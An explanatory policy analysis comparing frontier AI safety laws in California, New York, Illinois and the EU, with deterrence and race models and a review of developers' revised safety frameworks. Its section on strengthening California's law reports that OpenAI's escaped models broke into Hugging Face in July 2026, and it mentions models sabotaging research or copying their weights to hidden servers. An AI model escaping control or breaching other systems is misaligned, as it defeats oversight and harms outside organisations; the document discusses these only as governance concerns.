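The EU's AI Act covers more developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

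The requirement to write a safety framework comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. It also agrees to report to the AI Office on each new model's risks and safeguards. The chapter specifies the framework's contents in more detail than SB 53 does, and it requires every signatory to consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

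Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but is still bound by the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

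| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no minimum revenue |
| **Who writes the policy** | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, to the Code's specification if it signed |
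| **Duty to follow it** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to follow it; the Act requires all covered developers to mitigate systemic risks |
| **Checking** | State receives reports; no routine audit | Dedicated office receives reports and can make rules | Independent audit every year | Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
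| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; Commission's power to fine from August 2026 |

(The Illinois penalties come from the version that the state Senate passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's copy.)

For Calder's three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. In the EU, the maximum for a company of Calder's size would be $24 million. The laws also differ in whether a company can comply with a poor framework. In California, Calder complies as long as its framework covers the ten matters and it follows that framework. In the EU, the Commission could still find that Calder had failed to mitigate the risk.

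### Why legislators let developers write the rules

Legal scholars call this design management-based regulation, because the law obliges an organisation to write and follow its own safety plan rather than prescribing the safeguards. A legislature could instead prescribe the precautions, for instance by requiring every developer to run a particular set of hacking tasks, but lawmakers do not know which precautions work for frontier AI. It could also limit the result, for instance by setting a maximum yearly chance that a model contributes to a catastrophic cyberattack, but there is no way to measure the chance of such an event, which may never have happened before.

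California's politics also favoured a lighter law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose a policy, which led to SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). In its findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice but that their reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. It wanted to improve that reporting without burdening smaller companies, and making the existing practice compulsory served both aims.

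An earlier draft of the law required annual third-party audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't include the audit requirement.

The best argument for flexibility is that knowledge about testing changes faster than legislation. When Anthropic's first-year review found weak tests, the company could correct them in the next round. If a statute had fixed the original method, every developer would have had to keep running a test that experts knew was too weak, alone or alongside another, until lawmakers amended the statute. Developers also build different products, and a useful test for a coding agent may be of little use for a model that designs proteins.

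Critics object that companies then choose the standards they are judged by. For example, xAI could include its loose limit on dishonesty in a framework under SB 53 without breaching the law. The duty to comply may even discourage good policies. A company that promises ten attempts per task risks a penalty if its testers stop at nine. It would risk very little if it promised only to test "as appropriate", so a cautious lawyer would advise the vaguer wording.

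Companies published vague safety frameworks before SB 53, even though journalists, customers and rival firms could criticise them for it. This weakens the argument that publication deters companies from writing vague frameworks. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates recognised standards, which could raise expectations as standards bodies publish more of them, but a company can describe its approach to a standard without meeting it.

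It makes sense to let developers choose how to test their models, because they know more about testing than legislators do. The argument for letting them decide how much risk the public should accept is much weaker, since they have no comparable expertise and profit from a higher limit. A law could let developers choose their test methods and still let a public authority reject their risk thresholds. The EU comes closer to this than the American states do.

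### Proposals to strengthen California's law

The first major test of SB 53's coverage came in July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is plausible given the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models concerns controls that a developer places on its own model, so an attack on another company doesn't trigger it by itself.

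OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and on 21 August it asked California to amend the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and it asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* described this as a surprising reversal, since OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The company now called the law an "important foundation".

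SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require them to monitor a model during a test. The amendment would close that gap, but OpenAI's proposed definition is narrow and closely fits the incident the company had just experienced. The definition might not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research or copied its weights to a hidden server, because those acts might not involve another organisation's confidential information.

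In September, OpenAI backed four more California bills, two of which concern checks that SB 53 lacks. SB 813 would create a framework for independent AI safety assessments, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company was also asking Congress for mandatory national rules. OpenAI has since argued that the industry needs shared standards on when development should slow or stop, which SB 53 leaves to each company's framework.

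AB 1405 addresses a problem with mandatory audits, which is that a developer can hire the least demanding auditor if anyone can call themselves one. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety, but the developer chooses and pays them.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law pre-empts it. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting state law on frontier AI. California's duties remained in force, and those of New York and Illinois were due to follow.

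Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to block it through Congress and the executive branch. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The task force began in January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in the spring that other parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were onerous.

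In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, counters that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to pre-empt state law.

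A bipartisan bill in Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws, though it would replace them with similar duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework, as in California. Licensed auditors would also check their compliance every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If Calder left a violation uncorrected for a month, it could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

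The two representatives introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require safety plans, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations. It would also stop states from adding new substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

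The trade group CCIA argues for a single national rulebook because state laws differ, and it counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. This argument is weaker for frontier safety, where the three states use nearly the same definitions and require nearly the same framework. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this a de facto national standard. A developer could probably write one document for all three states, then report incidents within 72 hours and hire the auditor that Illinois requires.

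The November elections made it less likely that Congress would simply remove the state rules. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal rules and let states keep rules that protect the public more. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

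A federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force, is easier to apply to deadlines than to audits. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour rule would survive. An audit every six months by a licensed firm, as in the June draft, might protect the public better than Illinois's annual audit, or worse if the federal auditor's findings stayed secret. Developers would not know which law to follow until someone decided which was more protective.

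## Why would a legal duty change a developer's behaviour?

People inside a company still decide whether to run a test, even when the law requires it. They might comply because they fear the consequences of being caught if they don't, because their rivals now have the same duty, or because they think they should obey the law. They might also protect themselves by promising less.

### Deterrence

A company that cares only about money will comply if

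p(F + R) > G

where p is the chance that someone discovers the breach, F is the fine, R is everything else the company loses on discovery, such as customers or lawsuits, and G is what it gains by skipping the step.

Suppose that Calder, the hypothetical developer with $800 million in annual revenue, would gain $10 million by skipping its cyberattack test, mostly because staff could start using the model sooner. If the chance of discovery is 50% and the fine is $1 million, California's cap for one violation, the expected fine is only $500,000. Compliance therefore pays only if discovery would also cause more than $19 million in other losses, since 0.5 × ($1 million + $19 million) = $10 million. That is about 2.4% of Calder's annual revenue, and losing one large customer could cost as much.

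California's fine hardly matters in this example. If the state doubled it, R would still have to exceed $18 million. If the chance of discovery rose from 50% to 80% instead, R would have to exceed only $11.5 million. On these numbers, Illinois's annual audits should deter Calder better than New York's higher fines for repeat violations. The EU's maximum fine for a company of Calder's size, $24 million, would be enough to deter it without any other losses, if the Commission actually imposed it.

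A company can also lose customers by breaking a voluntary promise, so not all of R is due to the law. Suppose discovery would cost Calder $25 million in lost business. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a broken voluntary promise, the expected loss is $5 million and Calder skips the test. If whistleblower protections and reporting duties raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss is $13 million, only $500,000 of it from the fine, and Calder runs the test.

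A fine also fails to deter a company that can't pay it, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of this problem among major AI developers. It gives more weight to the risk that victims could not prove what caused their injury, for instance when many AI systems interact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed or hard to trace. R may therefore be small for the harms that worry the public most.

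The condition also assumes that decision-makers estimate these quantities and act on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a private risk. The experiment paired 338 participants in a race where an unsafe move advanced a player by 1.5 steps and a safe move by one. Unsafe moves also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

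Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people played unsafe. The opponent's last move predicted their choices much better. The odds of an unsafe move were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had played unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses had failed, and a setback in a game is different from a fine on a company with a legal department. Still, the result suggests that penalising each company separately could leave much of the pressure to cut corners in place.

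### Coordination

Calder may want to test carefully but worry that a rival won't. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Calder's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Calder is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Calder skips tests** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Calder does better by skipping, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival takes care, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival skips. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both took care.

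A legal duty adds an expected penalty for skipping, say 1.5. Calder then gets 2.5 instead of 4 when it skips against a careful rival, and 0.5 instead of 2 when both skip. Taking care still gets it 3 against a careful rival and 1 against one that skips, so care is now better whatever the rival does. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect. Both companies then take care, neither pays the penalty, and both are better off than before the law.

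A company could therefore sincerely support a law that restricts it. This may be partly why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, although they might also have wanted to avoid a stricter law.

The penalty has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to Calder, Calder takes care and the rival does not, so Calder gets 1 and the rival gets 4. That is worse for Calder than having no law. A developer abroad that ignores American law, or one just below the revenue threshold, could put a regulated company in this position.

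The same duty also needs to apply to the companies, and the American laws only partly ensure this. A rival that promises less in its framework than Calder does can legally do less testing.

### What happens in more detailed race models

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The model uses "enmity" to measure how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

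If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a law, but it is easy to add one. If the law set a minimum safety level of 0.8 for both teams in the example with a 50% chance of disaster, each would still like to go lower, so both would choose exactly 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall to 20%, and neither team's odds of winning would change.

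In a model of two teams racing to build AI, information can make the race more dangerous. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own skill, or both teams' skills. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This seems to be an argument against laws that require developers to publish test results.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust. AI developers release models every few months and react to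 one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to the truth. It favours disclosure, particularly about models that a company has so far used only internally.

Fudenberg and Koh also show when firms might slow down without a law. Firms race when the danger to their own profits is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either behaviour can sustain itself, so a law might achieve a good deal simply by convincing each firm that the other will slow down. But the firms in this model count only their own losses, so they could keep racing at a level of danger that the public would find intolerable.

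Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation would help at all. Their developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Those who ignore safety move v times as fast as those who don't, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the final prize is large, the outcome depends on that risk:

- below 1 − 1/v, developers ignore safety, and on average they are better off for it;
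- between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), they would all be better off with safe development but drift into ignoring safety;
- above 1 − 1/(3v), they choose safety without any regulation.

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, regulation improves the outcome only when the risk of a catastrophe is between 33% and 78%, a range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Below 33%, they argue, it would hold back useful innovation. This conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. The model averages only the competitors' payoffs, but a 30% risk of a catastrophe for the public would not be acceptable just because developers gained from it on average. If harm to outsiders were included, regulation could be worthwhile at a far lower risk.

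The same group then looked at how to penalise unsafe developers without also penalising harmless risk-taking. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. These penalties could produce safe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but they also suppressed risk-taking that was beneficial in the model. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoided that problem in several scenarios.

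*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines another approach, in which developers choose whether to commit to safety and only those who break a commitment are sanctioned. In the dilemma zone, the successful strategy was to commit, act safely if the other side also committed, and punish developers who broke their commitment. Where the risk was low, developers declined to commit and took risks openly. When punishment was costly relative to its effect, some developers made the commitment and broke it.

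Developers in this design choose whether to sign, but are bound once they do, so it offers little support for pledges like the Seoul commitments, which had no sanctions. SB 53 is a closer match, since developers choose their own promises and are penalised for breaking them. But in the model, a commitment always means full safety, which SB 53 doesn't require, and everyone can see who has refused to commit.

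None of the American laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, suggests that this could matter a great deal. Gan models three laboratories in the "takeoff period", the time between the arrival of AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Rule | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
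|---|---|---|
| None: the laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common limit on research, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit on research, with no maximum delay | 69 months | 6% |

If a rule instead made all three laboratories raise the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, partly because they would race faster in response. Restraint by one laboratory would achieve much less than a rule for all three.

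The percentages aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at an assumed speed. The comparison between rules is more useful than any single figure. Even if a law made every developer test properly, they could all still have a strong reason to hurry.

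### Norms

People also obey laws when they would benefit from breaking them. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding and illegal parking for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who thought the authorities were legitimate, or entitled to obedience, reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Residents' views of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair.

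Tyler studied individuals and relied on self-reports, so his findings don't transfer directly to companies. But individual engineers and managers carry out a company's tests. When nobody would notice a shortcut, an engineer may still run a test properly if they think it is sensible, but do the minimum if they regard it as paperwork. This could help compliance with SB 53, because the rules it enforces come from the company's own framework, which staff may already respect.

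A penalty can also weaken the motives people already had. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied parents who arrived late to collect their children from ten Israeli day-care centres, which forced a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine, and lateness increased significantly. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness did not come down.

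One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy, an effect economists call crowding out. Another is that parents hadn't known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and they took a modest fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise that a penalty can change what people know about their arrangement.

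A large AI developer could reason in the same way. California's cap for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. Executives who had seen a safety promise as a matter of honour might start to treat the penalty for breaking it as a modest business expense.

There are reasons to doubt that this would happen often. Parents at the day-care centres paid a small, known charge and faced no further consequences, whereas a company that breaks SB 53 may have to defend itself in court against the Attorney General, with reporters watching. The day-care result may also not be typical. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people about similar situations and found that fines deterred them, with very little sign of crowding out. Their answers returned to where they had started when the fines ended. But respondents had nothing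 at stake in their hypothetical answers, and Metcalf and colleagues note that a survey is not a field experiment, so the disagreement remains open. Crowding out seems most likely when a fine is small, predictable and free of stigma.

### Dilution

Under a law that penalises broken promises, a company can reduce its risk by following its existing policy, but it can also change the policy to promise less.

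A simple model shows how. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. A company chooses the strictness of its framework, s. Strictness brings it a benefit of bs, because customers, staff and officials trust it more. It also brings an expected penalty of pFs², where p is again the chance of discovery and F sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows faster than the benefit because a strict framework contains more promises, and each is harder to keep. The company does best when bs − pFs² is as large as possible, which happens at

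s = b/(2pF)

With b = 1 and pF = 0.5, the company chooses a policy strictness of 1. If the state doubles pF to 1 by raising fines or improving detection, the company halves the strictness to 0.5.

A legal minimum above 0.5 changes the company's choice. The company wants to be as close to 0.5 as possible, so it chooses the minimum.

| Enforcement (pF) | Legal minimum | Strictness chosen | Net benefit to the company |
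|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.24 |

In the last row, the company loses money by having a framework that meets the minimum. It might leave the market or try to stay below the law's thresholds. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a much more detailed model of an AI provider and its business customers. A required minimum raises spending on safety, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The paper covers everyday failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

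The results of models like these depend on their assumptions. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak standard that applies only to the businesses adapting an AI model can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both the AI model's creator and those businesses improve safety and can leave them all better off. Tsoy found no such backfiring and attributes the difference to how the two analyses treat costs and competition. The state laws on frontier AI avoid the arrangement that backfired because they place duties on the companies that train the AI models.

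A legal minimum prevents developers from weakening their safety frameworks only if it covers how strict the frameworks must be. SB 53 specifies which topics a framework must address but not how strict it must be. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks comes closer to a real minimum.

Dilution isn't inevitable even without a minimum. If customers trust a promise more because the state can enforce it, b rises too. If b and pF both double, the company stays at a strictness of 1. A weaker text also doesn't always lead to weaker conduct. A company that promised ten attempts per task but usually made five is no less safe if it now promises five and makes them.

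### What evidence could contradict these explanations

Each explanation leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Compliance improves most where outsiders can discover a breach, and least for expensive steps | Companies carry out expensive steps just as reliably when nobody can check |
| Coordination | A company takes more care once its rivals have the same enforceable duty | It cuts the same corners as before, and still does so when all its rivals take care |
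| Legitimacy | Staff follow rules they consider fair even when discovery is unlikely | Compliance depends on the chance of discovery, whatever staff think of the rule |
| Crowding out | After a small fine arrives, companies drop precautions that the law doesn't require | Companies keep those precautions or add to them |
| Dilution | Frameworks become vaguer as enforcement gets tougher, unless the law sets a minimum | Frameworks stay as specific as before or become stricter |

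Illinois will provide a useful test in January 2028, when its audits raise the chance of discovery without raising the fine. If deterrence works as the formula implies, companies should start to follow their frameworks more closely. Researchers will have trouble measuring any improvement because there will be no independent audits from earlier years for comparison. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks before the audits begin, and a company that removes its hardest promises in 2027 could pass its first audit without changing its behaviour.

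## What did developers change when the laws took effect?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect. Each company either rewrote its framework or published a second one alongside it. In its scorecard *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited all five with fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also said these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

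| Developer | Framework at the end of 2025 | New text | Date | Purpose the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework, beside the old policy | 19 December 2025 | SB 53 and other legal duties |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | Managing significant risks, in compliance with SB 53 |
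| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 8 April 2026 | Safety that keeps pace with more capable models |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1 of the same framework | 17 April 2026 | Addressing severe risks from frontier models |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, beside the old one | 28 May 2026 | SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |

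California's deadline clearly influenced the first two dates. Thirteen days before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI updated its framework two days before the law took effect. In August, xAI (2025) had described the framework as a policy on "significant risks". In December, xAI (2025) added catastrophic risks, the term SB 53 uses, and said that the framework complied with the law. By 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, xAI (2026) was also citing the safety chapter of the EU Code.

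The launch of Muse Spark could also explain the timing of Meta's new framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework together with a safety report on the model, which launched that day. Meta called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", and rewrote it even though the company had refused to sign the EU Code.

### Google's single framework

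Google kept using one document. A GovAI researcher, writing in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, tentatively welcomed this and argued that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't needed to write a separate one for regulators.

Version 3.1 is stricter than its predecessor in two ways. It adds lower thresholds, at which Google starts to assess and reduce a risk before the possible harm becomes severe. It also recommends better security for models that could help attackers, with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The same researcher criticised the new section on governance, which doesn't specify who can block a release.

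Google's rule on re-testing, however, seems to have become narrower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which reports the Midas Project's case against the companies, quotes the earlier rule. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires them only if Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

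If an update doubled a model's score on a coding benchmark, the old wording would have called for new evaluations. The new wording lets Google skip the full assessment if it decides that its reasons for accepting the risk still hold. Google also commits to a lighter check for changes in ability after rounds of further training, which may catch some of what the narrower rule would miss.

The second condition probably comes from the EU rules. OpenAI uses almost the same phrase for models under the AI Act, saying it will update its report on such a model if the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". If both companies adapted a European standard, Google used it to replace a stricter promise of its own. This would be a small but fairly clear case of a law weakening a voluntary commitment.

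### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's thresholds hardly changed, but its commitments for models that reach them did. The upper two of its three new tiers for cyberattack ability closely match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework specifies when each level requires safeguards, whereas in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards that it will tailor to the model. It also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

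The wording on outside experts is just as loose. OpenAI "may" ask them for advice, so it would comply if it never did.

The EU Code visibly affected which risks the framework covers. Signatories must consider harmful manipulation, and OpenAI lists it but defines no tiers for it because the company regards its approach as exploratory. OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer.

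OpenAI published all this almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In the meantime, critics treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding text. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of a breach in February, Fortune (2026) described the commitments at issue as legally binding in California. OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so it could argue that the more specific promises in the Preparedness Framework are voluntary.

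For EU purposes, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework, a longer text that outsiders can't read in full. The version the regulator holds may therefore contain firmer commitments than the public summary, or equally loose ones.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic said the new document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the older policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also cited the compliance framework as one of the documents it uses to meet requirements in New York and the EU.

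The table compares the two policies as they stood in January 2026. The details of the older policy's thresholds come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks with thresholds** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automation of AI research | The same weapons; cyberattacks; sabotage by AI and loss of control |
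| **Form of the thresholds** | Two levels of ability for each risk, mostly in qualitative terms | Tiers of ability |
| **Safeguards at a threshold** | A stricter set of protections for each level | Anthropic describes its "approach to mitigations"; Gallagher found none that were binding |
| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Anthropic halts deployment or development | Anthropic has discretion, on Gallagher's reading |
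| **Changing the text** | Board approval, and publication before the change applies | Publication with reasons within 30 days, as SB 53 requires |
| **Penalty under SB 53 for a breach** | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the accompanying policy. She complains that Anthropic put its detailed promises where no regulator could enforce them and gave the state a vague text instead. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

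The charge is convincing on safeguards, which matter most once a model is dangerous. If a threshold has no required response, the public learns that a model has become more capable, but the company can still decide what to do about it. The compliance framework does cover more risks, though, since it sets tiers for cyberattacks and loss of control. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and "designed to be easy to pass" is its inference about Anthropic's motives.

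Anthropic has a reasonable case for having two documents. A voluntary policy lets the company promise more than its lawyers would accept in a legal text, and revise its methods as it learns. Anthropic has revised the policy often, reaching version 3.4 less than five months after version 3.0.

The weakness of this argument became obvious in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its voluntary policy. Two months earlier, it had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Anthropic didn't strictly contradict itself, because it was talking about transparency practices and it dropped the pledge publicly. But readers of that praise could easily have thought that the law protected more than it did.

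The pledge probably would not have survived even if Anthropic had made the Responsible Scaling Policy its legal framework, because SB 53 would have let the company remove it by publishing its reasons, which it did anyway. With the policy as its legal framework, however, California could have penalised Anthropic if it broke the pledge in the 54 days between the law taking effect and the pledge's removal. Anthropic would also have faced penalties for breaking the promises in later versions of the policy, such as those on external review.

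### Which reports the public can count

SB 53 and the AI Act also created a flow of reports to governments, but the public sees little of it.

| Record | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new model | Anyone who visits the developer's website | The report, with any redactions |
| Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 |
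| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Request for information under the AI Act | The developer | Nothing, unless the Commission or the developer announces it |

Transparency reports are the easiest change to count. OpenAI published one with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro the same month, and Meta with Muse Spark in April. But Anthropic released such documents before they were required, so a simple total would exaggerate the law's effect. A better measure is the share of new models released with a report, especially at xAI, which released Grok 4 without one in July 2025. That share still depends on which models count as new or substantially modified, which developers initially decide themselves.

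The summaries of internal risks would reveal more, because they concern models that outsiders can't examine. If all five companies follow the default schedule of one summary every three months, California will receive 20 in the first year. The summaries are confidential, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, so nobody outside the state government can tell how many a company has sent, whether it has agreed a slower schedule, or how thorough its summaries are.

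Incident counts from California and the EU wouldn't be comparable. The AI Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, which fits poorly with a law on the underlying models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The EU Code has similar wording, but neither text is binding. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could count as an incident in the EU but not in California.

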